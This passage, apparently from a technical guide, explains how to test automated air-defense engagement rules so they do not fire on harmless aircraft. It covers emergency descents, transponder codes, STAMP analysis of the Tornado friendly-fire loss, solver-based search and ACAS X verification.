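The six conditions also have no minimum duration. Suppose an aircraft descends steadily at 2,600 feet a minute, and the system calculates the rate every five seconds from Mode C altitudes, which come in steps of 100 feet. The aircraft loses about 217 feet between updates, which registers as either 200 or 300 feet. A 300-foot change gives a rate of 3,600 feet a minute, so about one update in six exceeds the threshold although the actual descent rate never does. To prevent this, the example rule requires all six conditions to hold together for 10 seconds without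 a break.

The full rule also needs an order of precedence and an action for each mode. In this table, the first row that applies decides the outcome:

| Situation | Automatic mode | Semi-automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has ordered a hold on the track | No engagement | No recommendation |
| The track gives a valid encrypted reply | No engagement | No recommendation |
| An operator has labeled the track friendly | No engagement | No recommendation |
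| All six conditions have held for 10 seconds | The system fires after the review time unless a person stops it | The system recommends firing, and a person must authorize it |
| Anything else | No engagement | No recommendation |

The review time is also a setting. Patriot crews could set it anywhere from 0 to 30 seconds, and at zero the system guaranteed them no time to intervene.

The choice of mode is just as important. Despite the early warnings that Hawley recalled, the 1987 manual calls automatic mode preferred because the Army expected intense air attacks. The 1997 manual recommends it specifically against ballistic missiles. Testers should therefore find out which mode a unit actually uses for aircraft rather than rely on general guidance.

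### Three-valued conditions

The first condition in the example rule is meant to establish that the aircraft isn't friendly, but a missing reply doesn't establish that. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), published by the American services before the Tornado was shot down, gave guidance on situations that could hinder Mode 4. The interrogator in *FM 44-46* also distinguishes between an aircraft that doesn't reply and a device that isn't working, but the example rule treats both as "no reply".

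Testers can mark each condition as true, false or unknown. A statement that joins conditions with "and" is false if any condition is false, true if all are true, and unknown otherwise.

Suppose that the example rule had a seventh condition, "no flight plan received", and that the conditions on speed, heading, distance, altitude change and corridors were all true. The table compares two ways of treating missing data:

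| Evidence | Not a friendly military aircraft? | Not a known civil flight? | Result if missing data count as true | Result if missing data count as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid military reply, no flight plan | False | Unknown | False: no engagement | False: no engagement |
| No reply, matching flight plan | Unknown | False | False: no engagement | False: no engagement |
| No reply, no flight plan | Unknown | Unknown | True: the system fires | Unknown: a person decides |
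| A fighter pilot confirms an enemy aircraft | True | True | True: the system fires | True: the system fires |

Harmless aircraft are at risk in the third row. The first treatment counts a late departure that nobody can match to a schedule, like Iran Air 655's, as proof of hostility if the transponder is also silent.

Programmers can decide how a rule treats missing information without noticing. *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2022) translates a safety code for model aircraft into logic. One of its rules reports a violation if a crewed aircraft is present and the program cannot show that the model aircraft gave way. In this style of programming, "not" means "not shown to be true", so a missing record has the same effect as evidence that the pilot failed to give way.

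If missing data is treated as unknown, the system would refer many real attacks to a person, because attackers don't send friendly replies or file flight plans. That person might not have time to decide, so someone still has to choose what the system does with an unknown result. Under "weapons free", Patriot may fire at unknown tracks, so even a careful identification rule offers little protection.

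### Checking for conflicts and gaps

A set of rules has a conflict if two rules require different actions for the same track and neither takes priority. It has a gap if there is a possible track that no rule covers.

*Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System* (Sanders, 2009), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, proposes a set of rules that shows why these checks matter. It describes a design, not a fielded system. The rules unit would output "Shoot", "Don't Shoot" or "Wait". All ten policies begin with "Shoot if". One requires data from three sources, another requires at least an 80 percent chance of success, and the last allows a shot if higher leadership does not override the system.

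Sanders calls the policies constraints, so he presumably meant that a shot must satisfy all of them. But if a programmer entered them as ten separate rules, the system would allow a shot that satisfied any one of them. The last policy alone would then allow a shot at anything that nobody had vetoed. None of the policies covers when to wait, either. Sanders expected a suitable system to check the policies for correctness and completeness before anyone used them.

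Each of the example rule's six conditions can be true, false or unknown, which gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations, few enough to check them all. In 665 of these, at least one condition is false, so the system holds fire. In one, all six are true, and the system fires. The other 63 have no false conditions and at least one unknown, and the rule as written doesn't cover them. Its author has to specify what the system does in those cases, for example refer the track to a person. Real systems have far more conditions and settings, so testers need automated solvers to search the combinations.

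Checking rules in pairs isn't enough, because two doctrine statements that work well together may fail when a crew activates a third. Similarly, the right-of-way rules in *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) always keep two aircraft apart on a grid of routes but don't guarantee separation when a third aircraft is involved.

Settings that are harmless on their own can also combine to permit firing. Suppose a crew using the example rule switches off all the corridors while in semi-automatic mode. Every aircraft then counts as "outside every corridor", but a person still has to authorize each shot. Automatic mode may also be acceptable while the corridors are on, because they protect airliners on their normal routes. But if the corridors are off and the system is in automatic mode, an airliner descending steeply toward the site on its assigned route can meet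 all six conditions, and the system will fire unless someone stops it.

Patriot's 1987 logic allowed a similar combination. Staff could protect an area where friendly aircraft refueled by drawing a "weapons hold" volume around it. The software applied the volume only if it was active and a separate switch for all such volumes was on. If the switch was off, the area had the same status as the surrounding airspace. If that was "weapons free", a tanker labeled unknown became eligible for automatic engagement, even though the volume was still in the computer.

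### The safety property

These checks can show that a set of rules is complete and consistent, but a complete and consistent set can still be dangerous. Testers also need a safety property, which is a statement of what must never happen. One candidate is that the system never engages an aircraft behaving within civil procedures without independent confirmation that it is hostile. In temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "always" and "within 60 seconds" to ordinary logic, this becomes:

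always: (engaged AND within civil procedures) → independently confirmed as hostile in the previous 60 seconds

The arrow means "only if", and the 60-second figure is invented. Confirmation is independent only if it doesn't rely on the same data or assumption. A fighter pilot who sees the aircraft can provide it, but a second ship that received the aircraft's label from the first cannot. The property allows engagement after confirmation because an attacker could fly like an airliner.

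The example rule violates this property. Airliners carry no encrypted military transponder, so they all meet the first condition. An airliner in an emergency descent toward the site, outside every corridor, can meet the other five, and the rule requires no confirmation. One such flight is enough to show the violation, however rare it is.

The property has to apply to the real aircraft, not to the system's label for it. If it covered only tracks that the system classified as aircraft, a case like the Tornado shootdown would pass the test, because Patriot had classified the jet as a missile.

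A system that never fires would also satisfy the property. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes safety (nothing bad happens) from liveness (something good eventually happens). For air defense, "eventually" needs a deadline. A suitable companion property might require the system to engage every real attacker, or refer it to a person, within 10 seconds of the attacker coming inside 40 nautical miles.

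Another useful property is that losing data about an aircraft never by itself causes the system to fire. The example rule lacks this property too, because the system would fire on a friendly fighter that meets the other five conditions if its transponder broke. If missing data counted as unknown and unknown results went to a person, the system would refer that fighter to a person instead. To check for this property, testers have to run the same flight twice, with and without the data, and compare the results. Sogokon and colleagues use the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement that involves more than one run.

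### Why "civil procedures" is hard to define

The safety property depends on the phrase "within civil procedures", and those procedures were written for people. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) describes the same difficulty with road rules, which contain exceptions, conflicts and open-ended guidance that drivers have to interpret in context.

Britain's Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words. According to Sogokon and colleagues, Webster and colleagues tested a model of an unmanned aircraft's control system against these rules but put only three passages into formal logic. These covered turning right to avoid a head-on collision, turning left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and getting permission before taxiing. Sogokon and colleagues consider it impractical to formalize all the rules.

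Even those short passages don't specify how close two aircraft must be to be in danger of collision, or how far the "vicinity" of an aerodrome extends. A pilot can use judgment, but a formal rule needs a number, and whoever chooses it is partly writing the rule. The model-aircraft program similarly reduced "careless or reckless" flying to whether the pilot had a history of violations. That is easy to compute, but it may misclassify a careful pilot with an old violation or a reckless pilot with none.

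Testers can also start with a few passages, such as those on emergency descents, radio failure and diversions around storms. For each, they could record the original wording, the numbers they chose, and the approval of someone who knows how pilots fly in practice. NASA's FRET tool helps with part of this work by letting engineers write requirements in restricted English with an exact logical meaning.

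Testers also need to state their assumptions, for example that the system has the current list of corridors. A proof that relies on a false assumption doesn't show that the system is safe. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes checking an aircraft's decisions against part of the Rules of the Air as necessary but not sufficient for confidence in the aircraft.

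### Secret and local thresholds

Testers can do much of this work without knowing the real thresholds. They can replace 350 knots with a symbol and still find the empty corridor list, because that fault does not depend on the speed. To find faults that depend on the thresholds, a team without security clearance can record the speed, direction, distance and rate of climb or descent throughout each harmless flight. Colleagues with clearance can then compare those records with the real thresholds.

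When crews can change the thresholds, testers need the permitted range of each one. Suppose the example rule allowed five values each for speed, angle, distance and altitude change, giving 625 combinations. To look for false engagements, testers need only the loosest combination, which has the lowest speed, widest angle, longest distance and smallest altitude change. A flight that doesn't meet the rule at those settings can't meet it at stricter ones, provided the corridors and everything else stay the same. To look for missed attackers, testers need the strictest settings.

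Testing all the loosest settings together may also produce false engagements that no unit would see in practice, because nobody uses that combination. But crews may have good reason to choose loose settings, as with the broad missile criteria in the Tornado case.

This shortcut doesn't work for a points system like Patriot's, in which a change can raise one aircraft's total and lower another's. Testers would have to run the flights with all three sets of point values and with the volumes and corridors that each unit has entered. If a unit redraws a volume or moves, the earlier results may no longer apply.

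## Listing the harmless flights that could meet hostile criteria

Once the rule is in writing, testers need harmless flights to run against it. No public document shows how the Patriot and Aegis programs choose these flights, but engineers who study hazards in other fields usually search both backward and forward, and both methods suit this problem. Testers can work backward from each condition in the rule to the lawful flights that meet it. They can also work forward from what pilots do, in routine flying and in emergencies, to the conditions those actions would meet.

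### Working backward from the rule

A benign edge case can come from real behavior or from wrong data, so testers have to ask about each condition twice. For the example rule, the answers might look like this:

| Condition | Flights that really meet it | Flights that only appear to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No valid military IFF reply | Every civil aircraft; a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder or the wrong key | A friendly aircraft that replies to a faulty interrogator |
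| 2. Faster than 350 knots | Most jets in cruise; a slower aircraft with a strong tailwind | An aircraft whose track the system has confused with a faster one's |
| 3. Heading within 20 degrees of the site | Any flight to an airport near the site or beyond it | An aircraft whose direction the radar estimates badly during a turn |
| 4. Within 40 nautical miles | Any flight over the area | A more distant aircraft, if someone has entered the site's position wrongly |
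| 5. Altitude changing by more than 3,000 feet a minute | Emergency descents, steep climbs, some go-arounds | An aircraft whose track has picked up another aircraft's altitude |
| 6. Outside every corridor | Flights avoiding storms, diverting, surveying, or taking a shortcut that a controller offered | An airliner on its assigned route, if the corridor list is out of date |

Every civil aircraft meets the first condition, and an airliner bound for an airport beside the site meets the third and fourth on every flight. Only the conditions on speed, altitude change and corridors can keep that airliner from being classed as hostile, so testers can look specifically for lawful flights that are fast, steep and off their routes. An emergency descent is the obvious case to test.

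A returning fighter may well be flying fast, descending steeply and outside the corridors, so it depends almost entirely on its transponder to identify it as friendly.

Working backward from the current rule is quick, but it finds only flights that rule would catch. If a crew lowers the speed threshold from 350 knots to 200, slower flights could also meet the criteria, but the list won't include them.

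### Working forward from flight procedures

Pilots follow written procedures for most unusual events, so testers can read a procedure step by step and mark the hostile criteria each step would meet. The emergency descent is a good place to start because it is well documented.

SKYbrary's *Emergency Descent* (2025), an article in an aviation safety reference, gives the steps for a sudden loss of cabin pressure. The crew turn away from their assigned route before they descend, which can take them out of their corridor (condition 6). They then descend at or near the maximum permitted speed, with the engines at idle and the speed brakes extended, which will usually meet conditions 2 and 5. Any civil aircraft already meets condition 1. So a flight whose crew follow the procedure correctly can meet four of the six conditions, and the other two depend on where the defended site is.

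The steps vary by region. In some parts of Europe, crews should stay on their cleared track unless there is an immediate conflict, and the North Atlantic has its own procedures. Testers need the procedures that apply near the site.

Testers also need to know how steep an emergency descent is and how long it lasts. A Boeing 737-800 lost cabin pressure over the Alps in April 2012. According to Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, its descent rate first reached more than 6,000 feet a minute and fell to about 4,000 after some 20 seconds. The aircraft went from 30,800 feet to 10,000 in a little under five minutes, even though the mountains forced the crew to descend in stages. Another flight averaged about 3,900 feet a minute, based on figures in Euronews' *Ryanair plane makes emergency landing after plummeting 27,000 ft in seven minutes* (2018).

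Suppose a similar aircraft starts its descent 40 nautical miles from the site, flies toward it at 400 knots over the ground, and keeps descending at 4,000 feet a minute. By the time it is about 39 miles away, it has met all six conditions for 10 seconds. Even with a 30-second review time, the system fires at about 36 miles unless someone stops it. The descent lasts four minutes and 40 seconds and covers about 31 miles, and the aircraft would meet the rule for nearly all of it.

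No single profile is enough, however, because real crews don't all fly the maneuver in the same way:

- They may start late. The ATSB (2023), Australia's transport safety bureau, describes a crew who doubted a cabin pressure alert because the other readings looked normal. They began a precautionary descent about seven minutes after it.
- They may descend more slowly. SKYbrary advises crews who suspect structural damage to stay close to the speed at which the failure occurred.
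- They may be unconscious. Airbus' *Safety Innovation #9* (2023) describes a function that starts the descent by itself, after a countdown, if the crew don't react to a loss of pressure. Nobody on board might then answer a radio warning.
- They may be close to an airport. The British investigators of the AAIB (2025) reported an emergency descent by a cargo 737 that was approaching Edinburgh, where the crew found both air-conditioning switches off.
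- They may not declare an emergency. A South African 737 crew in September 2025 asked for an emergency descent from 36,000 feet without declaring one, according to the Accident and Incident Investigations Division's *Aircraft Serious Incident Report and Executive Summary*. They later reached Cape Town too fast to land and had to go around, so one flight produced two unusual maneuvers.

Testers can read the other procedures in the same way, starting with routine departures and approaches, then go-arounds, diversions and failures. Airliner procedures don't cover special-purpose flights. *Detecting Events in Aircraft Trajectories* (Olive, Sun and colleagues, 2020) provides a useful checklist of these, including firefighting, rescue, police, survey, test and calibration flights. It also includes zero-gravity flights, which are easy to overlook when starting from airliners and which climb and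 dive repeatedly so that researchers can experiment in free fall.

### A starting list for the example rule

This table combines the results of both searches. If the last column names a source, that flight's figures come from it unless they are marked as estimates. All other figures are rough estimates for illustration, which a real test team would replace with recorded data. The table omits conditions 3 and 4 because they depend on the site's location.

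| Flight | Ground speed (knots) | Climb or descent (feet a minute) | Duration | Transponder | Conditions it can meet | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency descent after pressure loss | 380–480 (estimate) | About 4,000, briefly over 6,000 | 5–7 minutes | Assigned code or 7700 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | BFU, Euronews |
| Steep climb by a lightly loaded jet | 200–400 | 3,000–6,000 | 2–4 minutes | Assigned code | 1, 5, sometimes 2 | Estimate |
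| Go-around | 140–220 | 2,000–4,000 | Under 2 minutes | Assigned code | 1, sometimes 5 | Estimate |
| Turn-back after take-off | 180–300 | 1,000–3,000 | 10–30 minutes | Assigned code or 7700 | 1, 6 | Estimate |
| Storm avoidance | 400–500 | Near zero | 5–30 minutes | Assigned code | 1, 2, 6 | Estimate |
| Radio failure | Normal for the flight | Normal | Up to the whole flight | 7600 | 1, 2 | Estimate |
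| Hijack | Up to 400 true airspeed | Near zero (estimate) | Unknown | 7500 or assigned code | 1, 2, 6 | FAA's *ENR 1.13 Unlawful Interference* |
| Civil transponder failure | Normal for the flight | Normal | Up to the whole flight | No reply | 1, 2 | Estimate |
| Medical diversion | 250–450 | 1,500–3,500 | 10–30 minutes | Assigned code or 7700 | 1, 2, 6, sometimes 5 | Estimate |
| Aerial survey | 100–200 | Near zero | Hours | Assigned code | 1, 6 | Estimate |
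| Zero-gravity flight | 200–450 | Far above 3,000, up and down | Under a minute each way | Assigned code | 1, 5, 6, sometimes 2 | Estimate |
| Police or government flight | 60–500 | Varies | Varies | Civil, military or none | 1, 6, sometimes 2 | Estimate |
| Friendly fighter returning fast with a dead transponder | 400–550 | 5,000–10,000 | 1–3 minutes | No reply | 1, 2, 5, sometimes 6 | Estimate |
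| Damaged friendly aircraft | 150–450 | Irregular | Up to the whole return | Partial or no reply | 1, 6, sometimes 2 and 5 | Estimate |
| Tanker circling near a ship | 350–450 | Near zero | Hours | Valid military reply | 2, 6 | Estimate |
| Helicopter near a ship | Under 160 | Under 1,500 | Minutes | Valid military reply | 6 | Estimate |

Only a few of these flights can meet every condition. Testers should keep the others on the list, because a wrong setting or another failure could cause them to meet the remaining conditions. For instance, the tanker would meet condition 1 if its transponder broke, and its circuit repeatedly points it at the ship.

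Other rules would pick out different flights. A civil transponder failure doesn't affect the example rule, which uses only military replies, but it removed the charter jet's only protection in the invented points system. The helicopter is far too slow for the example rule, but it might count as a "pop-up" in the 1987 version of Patriot if it rises suddenly from behind an island. The list should record how each aircraft flies and what it transmits, so that testers can check the same flights against a new rule.

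### What an emergency code should change

The example rule ignores transponder codes 7500, 7600 and 7700. It could stay that way, treat the codes as a reason to hold fire, or treat them as suspicious.

A rule that ignores emergency codes is simple, and an attacker gains nothing by sending one. The codes are also missing in some real emergencies. According to SKYbrary's *Emergency Transponder Codes*, an aircraft already receiving an air traffic service normally keeps its assigned code in an emergency. Flightradar24's *Are flights squawking 7700 more often?* gives the example of Alaska Airlines 1282, whose pilots didn't send 7700 after a door plug blew out because they were already talking to controllers. A code can also disappear partway through an emergency. FAA's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems* allows American controllers to move most aircraft from 7700 to an ordinary code once they have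 radio and radar contact. But a rule that ignores the codes may discard the only innocent explanation for a sudden dive.

The case for holding fire is that nearly everyone who sends the emergency code 7700 in peacetime is in trouble. Flightradar24 counted an average of only 36 such flights a week from late December 2022 to mid-March 2024, so a site would seldom have to make the exception. In wartime, however, an attacker could also send the code. Keeping the exception secret would not help for long, since an enemy could fly a drone that sends 7700 and see whether it is shot at.

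Treating the codes as suspicious makes most sense for 7500, because a hijacker may intend to use the aircraft as a weapon. But a hijacked aircraft is full of passengers, and the code may be a mistake. Pilot Mall's *A Nuts-and-Bolts Guide to Transponder Codes* warns that pilots with older equipment can accidentally pass through an emergency code while dialing another. Executive Flyers' *Emergency Transponder Codes* describes a crew bound for Alaska who set 7500 because a controller told them to, although nobody had hijacked them. Two F-15s escorted them to Whitehorse in Canada. A rule that counted 7500 as hostile could have caused a false engagement.

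Even a real hijack can look more hostile because the crew are following official advice. The FAA advises the pilots of a hijacked American airliner, once they have left their cleared route, to try to stay at or below 400 knots and fly toward the destination the hijacker has announced. A crew flying at 400 knots would be within that advice but over the example rule's limit of 350 knots.

A better option than any of the three is for the code to make the system keep the track's label but stop automatic firing for a limited time and alert a person, who would then decide. Patriot similarly alerts an officer to an emergency reply. The person could use each code to reconsider particular evidence. A crew squawking 7600 probably can't answer radio warnings, so their silence is weak evidence of their intentions. A 7700 code could explain a sudden turn or descent, and 7500 is a reason to contact whoever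 has authority over hijacked aircraft.

An attacker could still exploit this rule but would gain less. If the delay is 30 seconds, an aircraft flying at 600 knots gets five nautical miles closer. A site that can't give up five miles needs a shorter delay, as well as a plan for a raid in which every attacker squawks 7700 and the crew receive a dozen alerts at once. The rule should never count the absence of a code against an aircraft.

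Testers can check all this by flying the same emergency with the code, without it, and with the code lost halfway through. They should then have a simulated attacker use the code.

### Adding cases from records and people

Accident reports contain measured figures, but they cover only a small part of what goes wrong. The ATSB searched its database for pressurization failures between January 1975 and March 2006 and found 517, or about 16 a year in one country. Two were accidents and eight were serious incidents, so a tester who read only the reports on those ten would miss the other 507.

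The reports can also leave out details a tester needs. The South African investigators traced the 737's problem to a pressure controller and listed its fault codes, but they didn't give the descent rate or the transponder code.

Airlines record much more about each flight than transponders broadcast, but they don't share it openly. *Quantitative Assessments of Runway Excursion Precursors using Mode S data* (2019) therefore uses transponder signals picked up by volunteers' receivers, and testers can do the same. *Reference datasets for in-flight emergency situations* (2020) is a public collection of flights that sent the emergency code 7700 between January 2018 and January 2020. Traffic-viz's *Analysing in-flight emergencies using big data* lists 31 of these flights as involving cabin pressure problems or cracked windshields. Most such flights descended rapidly to around 10,000 feet, and 27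 of the 31 diverted. Other flights in the collection dumped fuel, returned to their departure airport, or made several attempts to land.

Every flight in that collection sent 7700, so it leaves out emergencies in which the crew kept their assigned code. Testers should also search ordinary traffic by behavior. They could find every flight that exceeded both 350 knots and 3,000 feet a minute for at least 10 seconds, then try to learn why. They should give the most attention to flights that nobody can explain.

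Public flight recordings have gaps in the places that matter most to a warship. Sun, Olive and colleagues (2025) say in *OpenSky Report 2025* that their network has limited coverage over oceans and remote regions because it has few receivers there. Olive and colleagues add that the tracks of government aircraft are often obscured.

Where no recordings exist, testers can build flights from other information. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (Weinert, 2019) had no recordings to draw on for inspection drones, which did not yet routinely fly beyond their operators' sight. It instead used maps of power lines, pipelines, railways and other features to work out where encounters might occur. For a ship, testers might use a map of oil platforms and the helicopter bases that serve them.

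Pilots and controllers can correct the figures as well as suggest cases. In *Emergency descent rates*, an air traffic control instructor posting on a pilots' forum as Bern Oulli (2002) described rewriting radar exercises that included a loss of cabin pressure. The simulator's programmers wanted to model the emergency descent as a fast routine descent plus 10 percent. The instructor thought the real figure was "a lot more" and asked pilots for numbers. One forum post is weak evidence about simulators in general, but a test team could easily make the same mistake and approve a rule after testing it against a descent that is much too gentle.

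Controllers also know what to expect on the radio in an emergency. ROVACC's *Emergency descend*, a page of controller training notes, says to expect a descent without warning and poor or no radio contact because the pilots are wearing oxygen masks. A ship's crew who challenged the same aircraft and heard nothing might conclude that it was hostile. Testers should ask pilots and controllers what they have flown or watched that would look strange to someone who had only a radar screen, because asking only about emergencies would miss the storm detours and survey flights.

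### Finding cases in which nothing breaks

All these sources tend to turn up cases in which some part has failed. STAMP, an accident model that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is useful for finding cases in which every part works as its designers intended. It treats safety as a problem of control, in which people and computers give instructions, receive feedback and act on their model of the situation. An accident can happen when that model is wrong.

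An analyst using STAMP draws the chain of command and looks for unsafe control actions. An instruction can be unsafe because nobody gives it, because it is wrong, because it comes too early or too late, or because someone stops carrying it out too soon. Take the instruction to load the current IFF codes:

- **Nobody carries it out.** The battery in the Tornado case had no Mode 1 codes.
- **Someone loads the wrong codes.** The aircraft's transponder works perfectly but gives invalid replies.
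- **Someone loads them at the wrong time.** An aircraft takes off before the daily change of codes and returns after it.
- **Someone stops too soon.** Three batteries get the new codes and a fourth doesn't, so one aircraft is friendly to three of them and unknown to the other.

None of these cases requires a broken transponder, so a list that contained only "transponder failure" would miss them all.

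McCarthy (2013) analyzed the Tornado loss in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised. He used CAST, the version of STAMP for past accidents. He started with the aircraft and the Patriot battery and worked up through the battalion and the RAF air wing to the land, air and combined headquarters. At each level he asked what the people there were supposed to control, what they knew, and why their decisions made sense to them.

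Several of his findings can be turned directly into test cases. The Tornado was making what he calls a combat landing, in which an aircraft stays high until it nears the airfield, then dives toward the runway. The air headquarters' speed and height procedures for that approach did not account for where the Patriot batteries were. Any aircraft that followed them might therefore have looked like a missile, so testers should run every published approach near a battery, not just the one the Tornado flew.

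McCarthy also noticed a weakness in the IFF check on the ground. The people who check an aircraft's codes would presumably use the same codes they have just loaded. That check would show that the equipment works but wouldn't detect wrong codes, so the aircraft could pass and still look unknown to every battery. He recommends an independent check.

Another case comes from his remark that two IFF modes can disagree, as when an aircraft gives a correct Mode 1 reply but no correct Mode 4 reply. The example rule accepts only encrypted replies, so it would ignore the Mode 1 reply and treat the aircraft as if it had not replied, which the rule's author may not have intended.

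According to the analysis, the battery's crew thought Mode 4 would be enough to identify friendly aircraft, and the Tornado crew trusted their own IFF. Both beliefs were reasonable but wrong. A crew who knew their IFF had failed might still have been in danger, because the RAF Board found that the instructions for flying without it were misleading. The list therefore needs a case in which the pilots know about the failure and follow bad instructions, as well as one in which they don't notice it.

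McCarthy worked from published findings about an accident whose outcome he knew, and some of his recommendations repeat the Board's. His thesis therefore can't show that an analyst would have thought of these cases before the war. STAMP also doesn't estimate how likely a case is. It is useful to testers because it leads them to examine decisions and instructions that a search for broken equipment would miss.

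### When the list is long enough

A list of harmless flights is never complete, so testers need criteria for when to stop adding to it. First, for every condition in the rule, the list should include at least one flight that meets it and one that only appears to. Someone should also have read every relevant procedure for the aircraft that use the area, and the list should include the procedures and records its compilers consulted.

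A stricter check is to have two teams make separate lists and compare them. If they overlap heavily, there is probably little left to find. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping:

cases missed by both ≈ (found only by A × found only by B) ÷ found by both

Olive and colleagues used two methods to search flight records for aircraft that changed runways late in their approach. A method based on fixed rules found 183 changes. A statistical method missed 44 of these but found 23 others. The two methods therefore had 139 changes in common, and the formula gives an estimate of about seven more that both missed (44 × 23 ÷ 139).

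The formula assumes that the two searches miss things for unrelated reasons. Here, the statistical method examined only the last eight nautical miles before the runway, and the rules required an aircraft to line up with a runway for at least a minute. Both would miss an aircraft that lined up briefly with one runway 10 miles out and then switched to another, however many flights the researchers examined. Two test teams with the same training could likewise miss the same cases, so one team should include working pilots or air traffic controllers.

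Suppose the backward team finds 30 cases and the forward team finds 28, with 12 in common. The formula gives an estimate of 24 missed cases (18 × 16 ÷ 12), so the teams should keep looking. If later rounds bring the lists to 40 and 42 cases, with 36 in common, the estimated number of missed cases falls below one. The teams must first agree on what counts as a separate case, or they could improve the result by merging entries.

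Testers can also have a colleague check the list against a known accident that its compiler hasn't studied, such as the Tornado loss. In that case, the list is incomplete unless it includes a normal return flight with an unnoticed transponder failure.

Other signs that the list is incomplete are easy to spot. Recorded traffic may contain a flight that meets the rule's hostile criteria but matches nothing on the list, each new interview may still add a case, or nearly all the cases may come from one country or one type of aircraft.

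Rarity is a poor reason to remove a case from the list. McCarthy cites a Pentagon task force's figures of 41,000 coalition flights and more than 60 Patriot units in the 2003 war. With that many flights and units, the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure would probably happen at least once.

Testers should review the list whenever the rule, the local procedures or the aircraft change. For example, before systems like the Airbus function existed, a tester could reasonably have assumed that an airliner making a controlled emergency descent had a conscious pilot.

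## Finding the combinations that meet the hostile criteria

Each entry on the list of harmless flights covers a huge number of variations. An emergency descent can start at any distance from the site, in any wind, with a working or broken transponder, and with various settings switched on or off by the battery's crew. Testers can't try every variation, so they have to search for the ones that lead to a false engagement.

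Four search methods suit this task, and it makes sense to use them in this order: a logic solver, which needs only the written rule; tests just above and below each threshold; covering arrays, which pack many combinations into few tests; and adaptive stress testing, which needs a full simulator. Public sources don't show whether the Patriot and Aegis programs use these methods. The best public record of such searches comes from a civil system that warns pilots of possible collisions.

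### A steep descent and an ordinary one

Suppose an airliner loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet. Its crew leave their airway, turn toward the defended site without knowing it is there, and descend to 10,000 feet at 6,000 feet a minute, with a ground speed of 400 knots.

time to descend = 25,000 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 4.2 minutes

distance covered = 400 × 4.2 ÷ 60 ≈ 28 nautical miles

This table compares that flight with one making an ordinary descent of 2,000 feet a minute at the same speed:

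| Condition in the example rule | Emergency descent | Ordinary descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No valid military IFF reply | Met | Met |
| 2. Faster than 350 knots | Met | Met |
| 3. Heading within 20 degrees of the site | Met after the turn | Can be met |
| 4. Within 40 nautical miles | Met for some or all of the descent | Can be met |
| 5. Altitude changing by more than 3,000 feet a minute | Met | Never met |
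| 6. Outside every corridor | Met after the turn | Can be met |

If the airliner starts its emergency descent 40 miles from the site and flies straight toward it, the airliner meets all six conditions throughout the descent and levels off about 12 miles away. It could start the descent as far as 66 miles away and still meet all six for the required 10 seconds.

The ordinary descent takes 12.5 minutes and covers about 83 miles, so the aircraft may spend much longer near the site, but it never meets the fifth condition. Even with the 100-foot steps in its altitude reports, the highest rate the computer can calculate is 2,400 feet a minute, which doesn't exceed the threshold.

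A steady 6,000 feet a minute is faster than the Boeing 737 descended over the Alps, but the 4,000-feet-a-minute descent in the previous section also met the rule.

### Searching the written rule with a solver

A logic solver is a program that takes a list of conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that no such values exist. Z3, from Microsoft Research, is free and widely used. Testers look for a false engagement by entering a description of what a civil flight can lawfully do, adding the six hostile conditions, and running the solver to see whether any flight fits both.

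In an example with invented limits, the description might allow a ground speed of up to 550 knots, and a descent rate of up to 3,500 feet a minute in normal flight or 7,000 in an emergency. It might let a flight leave its corridor only in an emergency, to avoid a storm, or with a controller's permission. With these limits, the solver might return an airliner in an emergency, 39 miles from the site and outside every corridor, flying toward the site at 351 knots and descending at 3,001 feet a minute.

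Testers can then rule out emergencies and run the search again. This time the solver might return a flight that is taking a shortcut offered by a controller and descending at 3,200 feet a minute because the controller asked the pilots to hurry. Perhaps nobody thought to put that flight on the list. Excluding each kind of flight as it turns up gives testers different cases instead of many versions of the same one.

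A result of "no solution" is even more useful, because it can prove a rule safe, which no number of simulated flights could do. If testers limit the civil flight's descent rate to 2,000 feet a minute, the solver reports no solution almost immediately, because a rate can't be both at most 2,000 and more than 3,000. The rule is therefore safe for ordinary descents at every speed, heading and distance. Sometimes the solver runs out of time before reaching either result, and testers learn nothing about whether a dangerous flight exists.

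Entering the rule can also expose gaps in it. The example rule requires all six conditions to hold for 10 seconds before the review time starts, but it doesn't specify what happens if the aircraft levels off during the review. Testers have to choose an interpretation before they can run the search. Under one interpretation, the system fires at an airliner that is already flying level at 10,000 feet.

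Sogokon and colleagues point out that this kind of check depends on whether the formulas keep the meaning of the original words and how faithfully the model represents the real system. For example, if a tester wrongly writes that civil aircraft never descend faster than 3,000 feet a minute, the solver will prove the example rule safe.

### How researchers checked ACAS X

ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The FAA developed it to replace an older system called TCAS. Like an air-defense system, it applies preset logic to tracks and has only seconds to act. Researchers have published a great deal about how they looked for its mistakes.

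ACAS X takes its advice from a table of scores that a computer calculated in advance. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) first worked out a "safe region" for each piece of advice. If the other aircraft is in that region and the pilot follows the advice, the two aircraft never have a near mid-air collision, which means being both within 500 feet horizontally and within 100 feet vertically of each other. The researchers proved this with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, and then compared the safe regions with the advice in the table.

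With the proof, each comparison needed only some arithmetic instead of a simulation of every possible future flight path, so they could check all 648,591,384,375 points in the table. Assuming that the pilot took three seconds to react, they found 15,160,434,734 counterexamples, or 2.3 percent. At each of these points, the table gave advice that they couldn't prove safe, although other advice was provably safe.

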